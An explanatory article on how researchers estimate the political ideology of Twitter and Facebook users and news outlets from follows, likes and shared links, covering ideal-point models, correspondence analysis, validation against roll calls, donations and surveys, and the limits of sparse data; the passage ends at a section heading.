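# Inferring the political ideology of social media users and news outlets from follow networks, interactions and shared content

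## What is being measured, and what an estimate is checked against

Political scientists and computer scientists use follows, interactions and shared content to estimate where social media users and news outlets stand between left and right. They give each user or outlet an ideology score, a number on a single axis that is negative for liberal and positive for conservative. Researchers use these scores to study polarization and the spread of news. Most of the work concerns the United States, and most of the data come from Twitter (now X) from before 2023, while the company still gave academics cheap access.

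Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the political ideology of one Twitter user and one news outlet. The user lives in Ohio, tweets under her own name and has a short profile. She follows three hundred accounts, a dozen of them political. She retweets, replies, writes her own posts and occasionally links to a news story. She has never been polled about her political views. The outlet is a website whose editors declare no party allegiance. The researcher can observe its articles, the people who share links to them, and the followers of its Twitter account.

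### Ideology and the things people confuse with it

An opinion is a view on one question, such as whether gun buyers should face wider background checks. Ideology is what many such views have in common. If a person's opinions on guns and taxes make it easy to guess her opinion on health insurance, one position can summarise all three. *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress* (Tausanovitch and Warshaw, 2017) describes a space in which policies lie nearer to or farther from what someone wants. A person's ideal point is the point in that space she prefers most. According to the paper, she can have an ideal point without having a favourite in mind, as long as her choices centre on a point in the space.

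They are also wary of calling these models' estimates "ideology". A person may have only one ideology, but her choice of which politicians to follow can depend on considerations that don't affect her vote, and a score built from follows will reflect those too.

Party membership is different from ideology, because a Democrat can be well to the left of her party or at its right edge and still have the same party label.

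An outlet's slant is easily confused with its audience's politics and with its reliability. Slant is the political lean of what the outlet publishes, including which stories editors pick and how reporters word them. The audience's politics can differ from this, since a local paper full of school sports may have mostly conservative readers because it sells in a conservative county. Eady, Bonneau and colleagues (2024), in *News Sharing on Social Media*, scored news sites from the links that politicians and ordinary users post, and they describe the scores as a reflection of the people who share the articles. Reliability, meaning whether the reports are true, is different from both slant and audience politics, since a fiercely partisan magazine can check its facts carefully and the lack of a visible lean doesn't make a site accurate.

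### Ideal points, from roll calls to follows

The social media methods developed from the study of roll-call votes, the recorded yeas and nays of legislators. If two senators both vote on 500 roll calls and oppose each other on 200, their disagreement score is 0.40. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, compare a table of these scores for every pair of senators to the mileage chart in a road atlas. A statistician can draw a reasonably accurate map of American cities from the mileages alone, and can map the Senate from the disagreement scores in the same way, without knowing what the bills say.

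Disagreement scores carry no information about the individual votes, so the fuller models give each vote a position too. Every roll call then has a cutting line, with the predicted yeas on one side and the predicted nays on the other. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, set out what has become the workhorse version. On a single axis it goes as follows. A legislator has an ideal point x. A vote offers her two outcomes, one at position y if the yeas win and one at position n if the nays do. The value she puts on each outcome is minus its squared distance from x, plus a random error, and she votes for the outcome she values more. Once the squares are expanded, the x² terms cancel and this remains:

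P(yea) = Φ(βx − α), where β = 2(y − n)/σ and α = (y² − n²)/σ

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and σ is the spread of the difference between the two errors. If the yea outcome is at +0.5, the nay outcome is at −0.5 and σ is 1, then β is 2 and α is 0. A legislator at 0 is then equally likely to vote either way, one at +0.5 votes yea 84% of the time, and one at −1 votes yea about 2% of the time. The size of β reflects how sharply the vote divides left from right. Educational testers use the same equation, with a pupil's ability in place of the ideal point and an exam question in place of the bill.

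x, α and β cannot be observed directly. The computer starts from arbitrary values, estimates the legislators' positions while treating the bills' positions as known, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until it has a stable range for each. For the House of 1999–2000, Clinton and colleagues correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes using one dimension.

The votes alone do not determine the scale, because shifting, stretching or flipping the whole map leaves every prediction unchanged. The researcher has to set the scale, for instance by placing the Democrat Edward Kennedy at −1 and the Republican Jesse Helms at +1, or by giving the legislators a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one and then choosing which end is the right. Zero is therefore the average of the legislators in the data or the midpoint between two chosen senators, not a neutral centre, and a +0.8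 in one study need not match a +0.8 in another.

The usual roll-call score is DW-NOMINATE, which is closely related to this model but uses a bell-shaped curve instead of the squared distance. Voteview's *About the project* describes it as a map that places legislators with similar voting records close together, and on which the main dimension for most of American history has been liberal versus conservative.

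Ordinary users don't cast roll-call votes, so Barberá, in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, treated Twitter users as the legislators and their choices to follow political accounts as the votes. This substitution is justified by homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others who are like them. The sociologists McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) define it as a higher rate of contact between similar people than between dissimilar ones.

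People resemble their contacts in age, city and taste in music as well as in politics, and Barberá grants that a whole Twitter network might cluster on any of these. He therefore used only the followers of politicians, think tanks, news outlets and similar accounts, reasoning that people choose among these accounts by ideological similarity. Eady and colleagues make the same assumption about shared links, but acknowledge that people also post stories to get attention or to break news, and can share only what their contacts and the platform's algorithm show them.

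### The criteria

Researchers check a score by comparing it with an outside measure, called the criterion. Every criterion is a proxy for ideology, and each misses different aspects of it.

Roll-call scores are the most common benchmark. They are based on hundreds of public votes with consequences, but they exist only for legislators, so they cannot be used to test the Ohio user's score. They also depend on which bills party leaders bring to a vote. The Bulwark, a political news site, gives the example of two bills, one to repeal the income tax and one to lower its rate by one percent. If all Republicans vote for both bills and all Democrats vote against both, DW-NOMINATE treats the two votes alike.

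A subtler error arises when people at opposite extremes give the same answer for conflicting reasons. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, in *Ends Against the Middle*, point out that this happens in surveys too. In Congress, the "Squad", a group of outspoken progressive House Democrats, sometimes vote against their own party's bills, perhaps because the bills do not go far enough. A standard model treats those nay votes as signs of moderation. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, found that it ranked the group's six members between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House of 2021–22. They then gave each majority-party member a probability of voting nay in protest whenever at least 90% of the party voted yea. With that one change, the six ranked among the seven most liberal members.

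Protest votes are rare, fewer than one in 500, and most members' scores hardly changed after the correction. But the corrected scores agreed better with scores from campaign donations than the standard ones did in 20 of 21 Congresses. Eady and colleagues had also found that the news four Squad members shared placed them to the left of 99% of Congress, while their DW-NOMINATE scores placed them near the centre of their party. So when a social media score and a roll-call score disagree, the roll-call score may be the one that is wrong.

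Party registration is a public record, and it covers ordinary citizens. Barberá matched 2,462 Twitter users to Ohio's voter file by name and by county or zip code, and most of the registered Republicans had scores to the right of most of the registered Democrats. Registration does not distinguish a moderate Democrat from a radical one, although Barberá got some gradation by counting how often each voter had registered with either party since 2000. Many states do not record party, and matching by name favours people who tweet under a real and uncommon name.

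Donating to a campaign costs money, so it is a more deliberate signal than a click. Among 2,707 users whom Barberá matched to donation records, 98% of those to the left of the median voter had given to Democrats and 90% of those to the right had given to Republicans. But few people donate, and those who do often donate tactically. Tausanovitch and Warshaw cite earlier findings that donors steer money to close races and that geography shapes who gives to whom.

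A survey can ask anyone willing to answer where they stand politically, but respondents interpret the answer options differently. One person calls everyone who is not a Republican "very liberal", while another, in an example from Tausanovitch and Warshaw, reserves the phrase for revolutionary socialists. The numbering of the scale also matters. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Opinion dynamics* that a scale from 1 to 10 has no middle option, yet many respondents seem to take 5 as the middle, which would shift people who feel centrist slightly to the left.

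Survey measures do not agree very well with one another, either. Eady and colleagues compared three for the same Twitter users: answers on eight issues, self-placement, and strength of attachment to a party. The three correlated with one another at 0.64 on average, and the news-sharing score correlated with them at 0.73 on average. Because the survey measures agree only this closely, a much higher correlation would be hard for any score to reach.

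In expert surveys, specialists place parties and politicians on an ideological scale. Barberá checked his estimates for parties in five European countries against the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, and the order of the parties was broadly similar, with some exceptions. Experts can rate politicians who have never voted in a legislature, but their ratings partly reflect reputation. Tausanovitch and Warshaw warn that experts may see a bombastic candidate as more extreme than the candidate's record warrants. Experts also cannot rate thousands of private users.

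Researchers usually check an estimate of a news website's ideology against a published rating. AllSides, an American company, sorts outlets into five classes from left to right, using panels of reviewers and surveys in which readers rate articles without knowing where they appeared. The ratings cover slant but not accuracy. Five classes are coarse, and a single label has to cover everything an outlet publishes. A researcher who checks a score built from an outlet's sharers against an AllSides rating is also comparing the politics of an audience with the lean of the content, which are different properties even though close agreement between them is informative.

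### Accuracy, F1, coverage and correlation

Accuracy, the share of cases that a method classifies correctly, overstates how well any method performs when one group is much larger than the other. The Senate passed the Open Housing Act of 1968 by 71 votes to 20. McCarty and colleagues' model misclassified three senators, an accuracy of 97%, but guessing "yea" for everyone would have made only 20 errors, an accuracy of 78%. They therefore prefer to report how much the model reduces the number of errors compared with that guess, which here is (20 − 3)/20, or 0.85.

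Studies of social media users more often account for unequal group sizes by using the F1 score. For each group, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of people given the group's label who belong to it, and R is recall, the share of the group that the method found. If a program labels everybody liberal in a sample of 90 liberals and 10 conservatives, its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for the liberals and zero for the conservatives, and the average of 0.47 is a fairer measure of its ability. With two groups of equal size, coin-flipping gives an average F1 of about 0.5.

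Coverage is the share of users or outlets for which a method has enough data to give a score. Eady and colleagues had 1,341 survey respondents who tweeted during the 2016 presidential campaign, but only 481 of them had posted links to at least five national news stories. The correlation of 0.73 applies only to those 481. The method gives no score for the other 860, who could well include the Ohio user, since she posts links only occasionally. Requiring more links would probably make the scores steadier but exclude more people, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its coverage.

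Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores fit a straight line. Studies of politicians report it more often than any other measure, but it needs careful interpretation when there are two well-separated parties.

Take two parties of equal size. On both the new score and the criterion, one party has a mean of −1 and the other a mean of +1, and within each party the standard deviation is 0.3. The gap between the parties contributes 1 to the variance of each measure and 1 to their covariance. The spread inside the parties contributes 0.3², or 0.09, to each variance, and 0.09 times the within-party correlation r to the covariance. So:

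overall correlation = (1 + 0.09r) / 1.09

| Within-party correlation | Overall correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 0.00 | 0.92 |
| −1.00 | 0.83 |

A score that orders the members of each party at random still correlates with the criterion at 0.92, and one that reverses their true order within each party correlates at 0.83. A bare party label, −1 for every Democrat and +1 for every Republican, would correlate at 0.96, the same as the score with real information about who is moderate. A high overall correlation can therefore show little more than that the method told the parties apart.

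The published results are similar to the second row. Barberá reports correlations with DW-NOMINATE of 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate, but 0.55 among Republicans and 0.61 among Democrats. Eady and colleagues report 0.96 overall and between 0.51 and 0.76 within parties, depending on the party and the chamber. The within-party correlations are respectable, and they are the informative ones.

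Tausanovitch and Warshaw compared six kinds of score for candidates, based on sources that included donations, Twitter followers and expert ratings. The scores typically put over 95% of candidates in the right party. Within parties, the average correlation between two kinds of score was 0.57 for Democrats and 0.42 for Republicans, so one score accounts for about a third of the variation in another among Democrats and less than a fifth among Republicans. The correlations alone are not enough to tell whether the scores measure different things or the same thing with a lot of noise. In the Congress with Twitter data, party alone correctly predicted 91.8% of House members' votes, and the Twitter score raised that to 92.4%.

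Scores with a weak within-party correlation can be good enough for sorting users into left and right, but not for identifying which Republicans are moderates. Peter King, a Republican congressman from New York, had one of the most liberal voting records in his party, but his Twitter score put him in its more conservative half. A disagreement of that size barely lowers an overall correlation of 0.95.

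## Placing users by the political accounts they follow

The Ohio user follows a dozen political accounts. Barberá's American list held 318, so if all twelve are on it, she does not follow the other 306. His 2015 model uses both the follows and the omissions. It treats each pairing of a user with an elite account (a politician, party, journalist, outlet or similar political account) as a yes-or-no choice, and estimates the positions that make the whole pattern of choices most plausible.

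### The equation

For a user i and an elite account j, the model is:

P(i follows j) = logit⁻¹(αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)²)

The part in the outer brackets is the log-odds of a follow, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds can take any value, and logit⁻¹ converts them to a probability: 0 becomes 0.50, +2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12.

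The user's ideal point is θᵢ and the account's is φⱼ, both on the same axis. Barberá squares the distance between them, so a distance of two units counts against a follow four times as much as a distance of one. The constant γ sets how much distance matters relative to the other terms. The term αⱼ is the account's popularity, which reflects both fame, since Barack Obama has more followers of every persuasion than an average member of Congress, and visibility, since people come across politicians who tweet often. The term βᵢ is called the user's political interest, but it also tends to be high for someone who follows thousands of accounts of all kinds.

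In the roll-call model the squared terms cancel, so the chance of a yea rises or falls steadily from one end of the axis to the other. The follow model keeps the squared term because it compares the user's position with only one other, the account's. At a given level of interest, the chance of a follow is highest among users whose position matches the account's, and it falls with distance in either direction. A socialist who doesn't follow a centrist Democrat therefore doesn't start to look like a moderate, whereas members of the Squad do in DW-NOMINATE when they vote against their party from the left.

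In this example, γ is 1 and a user at −1 has an interest of 0. An obscure liberal account at −1.2 has a popularity of −1. The log-odds that the user follows the account are −1 + 0 − 0.2² = −1.04, which gives a probability of 0.26. The table adds two conservative accounts, and a second user at +1 for comparison.

| Account | Popularity | Position | Chance that a user at −1 follows | Chance that a user at +1 follows |
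|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure liberal | −1 | −1.2 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| Obscure conservative | −1 | +1 | 0.007 | 0.27 |
| Famous conservative | +2 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The liberal user is about 18 times as likely to follow the famous conservative as the obscure one, although both are equally far from her ideologically. The user at +1 is 40 times as likely as the user at −1 to follow the obscure conservative, but only about seven times as likely to follow the famous one. Following a famous conservative is therefore weak evidence that a user is conservative. It is easily outweighed by one follow of the obscure liberal account, which is 90 times as likely from the user at −1 as from the user at +1.

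Not following the obscure conservative is hardly evidence of a user's ideology, because 73% of users at +1 don't follow that account either. Not following the famous one is stronger evidence, since only 12% of users at +1 don't follow it. Interest in politics also matters. If the user at −1 is very interested in politics, with a βᵢ of +2, her chance of following the famous conservative rises to one in two, which makes the follow even weaker evidence.

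To score a user, Barberá combines the probabilities for all the accounts on the list. He assumes local independence, meaning that, given the positions, popularity and interest, following one account doesn't affect the chance of following another. This assumption is convenient but probably not quite true. Twitter suggests similar accounts to people who have just followed one, so a user may follow four Fox News presenters within a minute. The model counts these as four separate pieces of evidence, so the user's score will look more certain than it is.

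### Why a follow should reveal anything

Barberá argues that following an account, though free, is a costly signal that carries the same kind of information as a vote or a donation, because it takes up attention. A user has limited time for Twitter, and every post from one account pushes another down the feed. Posts from a political opponent may also cause cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of facing claims that clash with one's beliefs. Barberá concedes that these burdens are obviously smaller than those of a campaign contribution or a vote in Congress, but thinks the same logic applies.

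He adds that Twitter is a news medium as well as a social network, and that a long line of research has studied selective exposure, the preference for information that agrees with one's opinions. Homophily explains why people would be drawn to politicians like themselves. Selective exposure gives them a further reason to follow those politicians, even if they don't want any kind of relationship with them.

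The assumption has held up reasonably well on a broader sample than his. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, used four years of data on a random sample of 1.5 million users. Those who followed any political elites followed their own side over the other by 90% to 10%. The model needs the popularity term to account for the remaining 10%. Without it, each liberal follower of Donald Trump would shift the estimate for either the follower or Trump towards the centre. The study also found that 60% of users followed no political elites, so the method cannot estimate their ideology.

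### Choosing the accounts and fixing the axis

The equation contains no information about politics, so how well the axis captures political differences depends on which accounts are included. In *Who Follows Whom?*, Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined geography, gender, age and race alongside partisanship in follow ties among 1.1 million accounts matched to US voter records. Any of these could have become the main axis if Barberá had used the whole network, which would also have been far too large for his computation.

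So he chose the elite accounts by hand. For the United States, he selected national politicians, parties, and media outlets and journalists who tweet about politics, and kept those with more than 5,000 followers. He stresses that the list should include recognisable figures from the extremes as well as ordinary partisans, because the choice of accounts determines what the axis measures. The method therefore relies heavily on the researcher's judgement, even though it looks automatic. If the list contained only party leaders, the scores might measure little besides party loyalty.

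The scale also has to be fixed, as with roll calls. Barberá gives the users' positions a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. To keep left and right from being reversed, he sets starting values of −1 for left-wing politicians, +1 for right-wing politicians and zero for everyone without a party. The estimates can move away from these values, so a Republican's position can shift left if liberal users follow him.

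Zero on his American scale is therefore the average position of a sample of people, most of them liberals, who had tweeted about Obama or Mitt Romney at least three times before the 2012 election.

### Elites first, then everyone else

After filtering out inactive, foreign and barely political accounts, Barberá had 301,537 American users. Each user has two unknowns, as does each of the 318 elite accounts. He estimated them by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation that repeatedly draws possible values for the unknowns and draws plausible values more often. The average of the draws is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. Running this on more than 600,000 unknowns at once would take far too long, so he split the work.

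In the first stage, he drew a random sample of 10,000 users who followed at least ten elite accounts and used them to estimate each elite account's position and popularity. In the second, he held those estimates fixed and estimated the users' scores. Under local independence, each user's score can then be estimated separately, so many processors can run in parallel. The second stage also re-estimated the 10,000 users from the first, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.999.

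Barberá compares the first stage to an expert survey in which thousands of respondents each contribute a little information about the politicians. He uses this comparison to answer the objection that Twitter users don't resemble the public. People who follow ten political accounts know more about politics than most, which makes them better judges of where a senator stands. This argument supports the senator's score, but it doesn't justify using the users' scores to describe Americans in general.

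### Correspondence analysis

Barberá, Jost and colleagues (2015), in *Tweeting from left to right*, estimated the ideology of 3.8 million users, about twelve times as many as before. The simulation was too slow for that many users, so they replaced it with correspondence analysis, a matrix method that finds the main axis along which users differ in the accounts they follow.

Such a substitute can work because the distance term −γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)² expands to −γθᵢ² + 2γθᵢφⱼ − γφⱼ². The first term depends only on the user, so it can merge with her interest, and the last depends only on the account, so it can merge with the account's popularity. The middle term, 2γθᵢφⱼ, is proportional to the product of the two positions. It is positive when user and account are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. We can therefore estimate the positions by removing the effects of how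 many accounts each user follows and how many followers each account has, then finding the numbers whose products best match what is left. Correspondence analysis does this in one pass. It works on shares of follows instead of log-odds, so it matches the original model closely but not exactly.

Suppose there are three users and five elite accounts. The first step is to record which users follow which accounts, with a 1 for a follow and a 0 for none.

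| | Activist | Democratic senator | President | Republican senator | Radio host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second step is to measure how far each cell departs from what chance would produce. Ada accounts for a third of the nine follows and the activist receives a ninth, so if users chose without regard to politics, the pair "Ada, activist" should make up 1/3 × 1/9 of all follows, or 0.037. It actually makes up 1/9, or 0.111, which is 0.074 more. Dividing this difference by 0.192, the square root of the expected share, gives a standardised residual of 0.38. The division keeps accounts with huge followings from dominating the result. The general formula for the residual is (p − rc)/√(rc), where p is the pair's actual share of all follows, r is the user's share and c is the account's share.

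| | Activist | Democratic senator | President | Republican senator | Radio host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| Ben | −0.19 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| Cleo | −0.19 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The president's column is all zeros. Everybody follows the president, so following the president distinguishes nobody.

The third step is singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into layers. Each layer has one number per row, one number per column and an overall strength called the singular value. Multiplying the three together gives that layer's contribution to each cell. The first layer comes closest to reproducing the whole table on its own. Here it has a strength of 0.71 and accounts for 75% of the variation in the residuals. The second layer accounts for the other 25% and separates Ben, who follows nobody at the extremes, from Ada and Cleo.

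The method treats only the first layer as ideology. Dividing its row numbers by √r and its column numbers by √c, with the left as negative, puts Ada at −1.22, Ben at 0 and Cleo at +1.22. The activist is at −1.73, the Democratic senator at −0.87, the Republican senator at +0.87 and the radio host at +1.73. The calculation used no information about party or policy. It placed the activist further left than the Democratic senator because only Ada follows the activist, while Ada and Ben both follow the senator. The president is at 0 and would be there regardless of party.

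The last step is to add new users without redoing the analysis. A new user's score is the average position of the accounts she follows, divided by the singular value. If Dee follows the president and the Republican senator, the average of 0 and 0.87 is 0.43, and dividing by 0.71 gives her a score of +0.61, halfway between Ben and Cleo. If she followed only the senator, her score would be +1.22. Following the president therefore moves her score towards the middle, even though the president contributed nothing to the axis. This is part of the reason a real user who follows mostly household names will get a moderate score.

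Barrie and Frey (2021), in *Faces in the crowd*, used this last step on people who tweeted from the Women's Marches, held across American cities in January 2017 just after Donald Trump took office. They located 2,569 users along the march routes in ten cities. Of these, 111 followed no elite account and so got no score, and the rest were mostly left of centre, as expected. But in Washington, where two other teams had surveyed marchers on the spot, the survey answers were further left than the Twitter scores. Barrie and Frey suggest that people in the middle of a protest may describe themselves as more radical than they would at home, but allow that the scores may also be off.

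Most researchers use an existing axis for scores like these. Barberá's *estimateIdeology2* (2020), a function for the statistical language R, takes the list of accounts a user follows and places the user on the axis from the 2015 study, with the elite positions unchanged since then. It rescales the result so that +1 is one standard deviation to the right of the average user in that study. The original users' scores ranged from −2.32 to +2.32. Anyone beyond that range gets a score of plus or minus infinity unless the researcher asks for a random extreme value instead. By default, the function also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 so that users with similar follows don't get identical scores. The same person's score can therefore differ slightly between runs.

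Barrie and Frey describe the results of correspondence analysis as effectively the same as those of the original model. However, Barberá's simulation also gives a range for every user, which is wide for someone who follows three political accounts. Correspondence analysis gives Dee a score of +0.61 from only two follows, with no indication of how uncertain that score is.

The choice of elite accounts affects the resulting scale. Gaughan (2024), in *Estimating Ideal Points of British MPs Through Their Social Media Followership*, applied correspondence analysis to 424,297 Twitter users and the 591 MPs who had accounts. With the Scottish National Party included, the main axis partly reflected the difference between Scotland and the rest of Britain, which distorted the scores of MPs from other parties too. Gaughan therefore built the axis without the nationalist parties and then projected their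 MPs onto it. The method works equally well on counts. *Political polarization of news media and influencers on Twitter* describes the same steps for a table of how often each user retweeted each influential account.

### Votes, donations, registration and state opinion

Barberá compared the American scores from his original model with the DW-NOMINATE scores of 231 members of the 2011–12 Congress. He repeated the comparison using roll-call scores from the model of Clinton and colleagues, and the within-party correlations were again modest, at 0.542 for Republicans (0.546 with DW-NOMINATE) and 0.675 for Democrats (0.610 with DW-NOMINATE). So the weaker agreement within parties isn't peculiar to DW-NOMINATE.

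The Twitter score accounts for about 30% of the variation in Republicans' voting records. Followers may be responding to how a politician talks on television, which may differ from how the politician votes. Barberá's estimates for public figures without a voting record still look sensible. The radio host Rush Limbaugh and the broadcaster Glenn Beck were among the most conservative accounts outside the parties, and the filmmaker Michael Moore and the television presenter Rachel Maddow were among the most liberal. Jon Huntsman, who ran for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination as a moderate, was near the liberal end of his party.

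For ordinary users, the donation records are the strongest test. The score was right for 98% of donors on the left and 90% on the right, or about 95% overall. Guessing "Democrat" for everybody would have been right for about 64%. The score also correlated at 0.80 with an ideology score based on the same people's donations, which is high for two measures that share no data. But that correlation again covers both parties together, and people who give money to politicians are easier to place than most.

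Barberá also compares the scores with the Ohio voter file, which covers ordinary voters, but gives no percentage of correct guesses for it. People who had registered as Democrats at least five times more often than as Republicans since 2000 had substantially more liberal scores than people who had registered more often as Republicans. Someone who keeps choosing the same party is plausibly more committed than someone who chose it once, so this is an indirect hint that the scores carry some information about how strongly people lean to one side.

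He also used what people wrote about themselves. Users whose profiles contained words like "conservative" or "GOP" were to the right of those who called themselves independent or moderate, who were in turn to the right of self-described liberals and progressives. Neighbouring groups overlapped somewhat.

Barberá also compared the score of the median user in each state with the share of the state's citizens who hold liberal opinions, as other researchers had estimated it from surveys. The correlation was 0.876, compared with 0.785 for Obama's share of the state's vote in 2012. He reads the difference as a sign that his axis is closer to ideology than to partisanship. That is a fair reading, but it is based on only about fifty data points. Taking the median of thousands of users also cancels most of the errors in their individual scores, so a method could rank the states perfectly and still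 misplace many of the people in them.

The order within parties is harder to test in Britain, where MPs vote with their party so reliably that roll calls are a poor guide to who is a moderate. Gaughan asked academic experts on British politics to place 30 MPs between left and right, and 70 experts replied. The follow-based scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.84 among the 13 Conservatives in the sample and 0.81 among the 13 Labour MPs, much higher than the American figures. However, the samples are tiny, and experts and Twitter users may be drawing on the same public reputations, which would raise the agreement whether or not those reputations are deserved.

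### Page likes on Facebook

While Barberá was working on Twitter, Bond and Messing (2015) did something very similar with internal data from Facebook, where users can "like" a politician's official page. As of 1 March 2011, 6.2 million American adults had publicly liked at least two of 1,223 official political pages, for a total of 18 million likes. The average user in this group had liked three pages, and one had liked 625.

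Their model is also based on ideological distance. A user likes a page if its position is sufficiently closer to her own views than the position of the status quo, which here means not supporting the page in public. Like Barberá, they add one term for how attractive the page is to everybody and one for how readily the user likes things.

Bond and Messing first applied singular value decomposition to the likes themselves, but the pages' popularity distorted the scores. Obama had 3.67 million fans, against an average of about 15,000 per page. He came out at the extreme left, Mitt Romney and Sarah Palin at the extreme right, and pages with few fans in the middle, whatever their politics. To correct this, Bond and Messing built a second table in which they counted, for every pair of pages, the users who liked both, and divided by the number of fans that one of the pages had. If a mayor has 10,000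 fans and 700 of them also like Obama, the entry is 0.07, the same as for a mayor with 1,000 fans of whom 70 like Obama. (More than 7% of Romney's and Palin's fans also liked Obama's page.) Singular value decomposition of this table, after centring, gave each page a score that no longer depended on its popularity. Each user's score was the average score of the pages she had liked.

Across 465 pages matched to members of the 2009–10 Congress, the scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.94 overall, 0.47 among Democrats and 0.42 among Republicans. Two Republican congressmen, Ron Paul and Jeff Flake, each had two pages, and each man's pages got similar scores, which suggests that the method gives consistent results.

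The overall figure is almost the same as Barberá's, which counts against the costly-signal argument. Bond and Messing describe liking a page as simple, relatively costless and undemanding. If likes separate the parties as well as follows do, the method probably doesn't depend on the signal being costly. It may be enough that liberals and conservatives tend to choose different people. Barberá's within-party correlations are higher, so costlier signals might still help with finer distinctions, but the difference could also arise because the Facebook users had each made very few choices and the two studies covered different Congresses.

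Facebook friends also tended to be ideologically similar (homophily), with a correlation of 0.69 between friends' scores across 327 million pairs in 2012. The correlation was higher for friends who interacted more, and among family members and couples it was highest for spouses. Some of this similarity may come from friends influencing each other's likes rather than from people choosing like-minded friends, since Facebook showed users which pages their friends had liked and friends could prompt one another to like a page.

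To check the users' scores, Bond and Messing ran a survey on Facebook. The response rate was about 2.6%, but it gave them 20,027 people with both a score and a description of their own politics. Liberals, moderates and conservatives formed three clear groups in the expected order, and so did Democrats, independents and Republicans. The score was much worse at distinguishing people within the groups. People who called themselves "very liberal" scored barely to the left of those who called themselves "liberal", and the "very conservative" scored barely to the right of the "conservative". Among the labels that users had typed into their profiles, the "very conservative" even scored slightly to the left of the "conservative".

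## Follow ties that are too few, mixed in motive or out of date

In November 2012, the 318 American political accounts in Barberá's study had 32,919,418 followers between them. He scored the ideology of 301,537 of those followers, less than 1%. Most of the rest were probably left out for reasons that had little to do with how many politicians they followed.

### Too few ties

Barberá dropped every account that had sent fewer than 100 tweets, had sent none in the past six months, had fewer than 25 followers, was outside the United States, or followed fewer than three of the political accounts. For the American sample alone, he also dropped accounts that had sent fewer than three tweets mentioning Obama or Romney in the three months before the election. The first four filters remove bots, abandoned accounts and foreigners. Only the fifth concerns sparse ties, while the sixth removes people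 who read about politics on Twitter but don't write about it. He doesn't report how many accounts each filter removed.

The European samples, which didn't have the sixth condition, give a rough idea of how much of the loss came from sparse ties and how much from the other filters. Barberá kept 3% of followers in Germany, 5% in Britain and between 11% and 13% in Spain, Italy and the Netherlands. American politicians have followers all over the world, so location and the condition about Obama and Romney presumably explain much of the difference between the American and European samples. In Wojcieszak and colleagues' random sample, about a third of the users who followed any political account followed enough of them to get a score. If that held for Barberá's 32.9 million, sparse ties would have cut them to about ten million, and the other filters would account for the rest of the loss. This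 is only a guess, because the two samples are so different.

At least one of the filters, the minimum of 25 followers, seems unnecessary. In *Mapping the political landscape from data traces*, Vendeville, Royo-Letelier and colleagues (2026) scored 978,206 followers of 883 French members of parliament. They dropped that filter, and the estimated positions hardly changed. They kept the minimum of three political follows because people who know national politics fit this kind of model better.

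Three follows are still very little evidence. Suppose that all liberal accounts are at −1 and all conservative ones at +1, and that a user's score is the average position of the accounts she follows. (Correspondence analysis also divides by a constant, which makes no difference here.) A committed liberal picks a liberal account nine times out of ten, about the rate that Wojcieszak and colleagues found for following one's own side. A centrist is equally likely to pick either kind. With three follows, only four scores are possible:

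| Conservative accounts among the three | Score | Chance for the liberal | Chance for the centrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 1 | −0.33 | 24% | 37.5% |
| 2 | +0.33 | 3% | 37.5% |
| 3 | +1.00 | 0.1% | 12.5% |

A score of −0.33 is more likely to come from the centrist than from the liberal. Counting everyone at −0.33 or below as liberal includes 97% of the liberals but also half of the centrists. With twelve follows, a cut-off of −0.5 still includes 97% of liberals but only 7% of centrists.

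The follow equation gives a similar result. If γ is 1 and equally popular accounts are spread around zero with a standard deviation of one, the standard error of a user's score is about 0.87 divided by the square root of the number of follows. With three follows, the standard error is 0.5, so a user with an estimated score of −0.5 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from −1.5 to +0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many follows. These error estimates are optimistic because the calculation assumes that each follow is a separate decision.

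A higher minimum would reduce coverage, so the alternative is to find other evidence about people with few political follows. Barberá proposed a third stage for his model, which would score these people by the politically interested users they follow. This could cover millions more users, but those ties are more likely to reflect family, work or a shared hobby, which is why he left ordinary users off his list of accounts. Errors in the followed users' scores would also carry over to the people who follow them.

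*In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024), a study of hostility between liberals and conservatives online, classified users by the text of their tweets instead of by whom they followed. The study first scored about 94,000 users by the elite accounts they had retweeted at least ten times. For the 40,000 of these users who also had a follow-based score, the two scores correlated at 0.89. The study then trained a language model to predict the retweet-based scores from the tweets of 80% of the 94,000 users, and used it to classify all 8.7 million users in the data as liberal (6.6 million) or conservative (2.1 million).

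That solves the coverage problem, but about 99% of the labels come from the language model, and the correlation of 0.89 applies only to people with many political ties. The model was trained on users who retweet politicians repeatedly, so it may do worse on people who rarely mention politics, the group the researchers needed it for. It also puts every user on one side or the other, although many users with few political ties may not belong on either.

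### Following the other side

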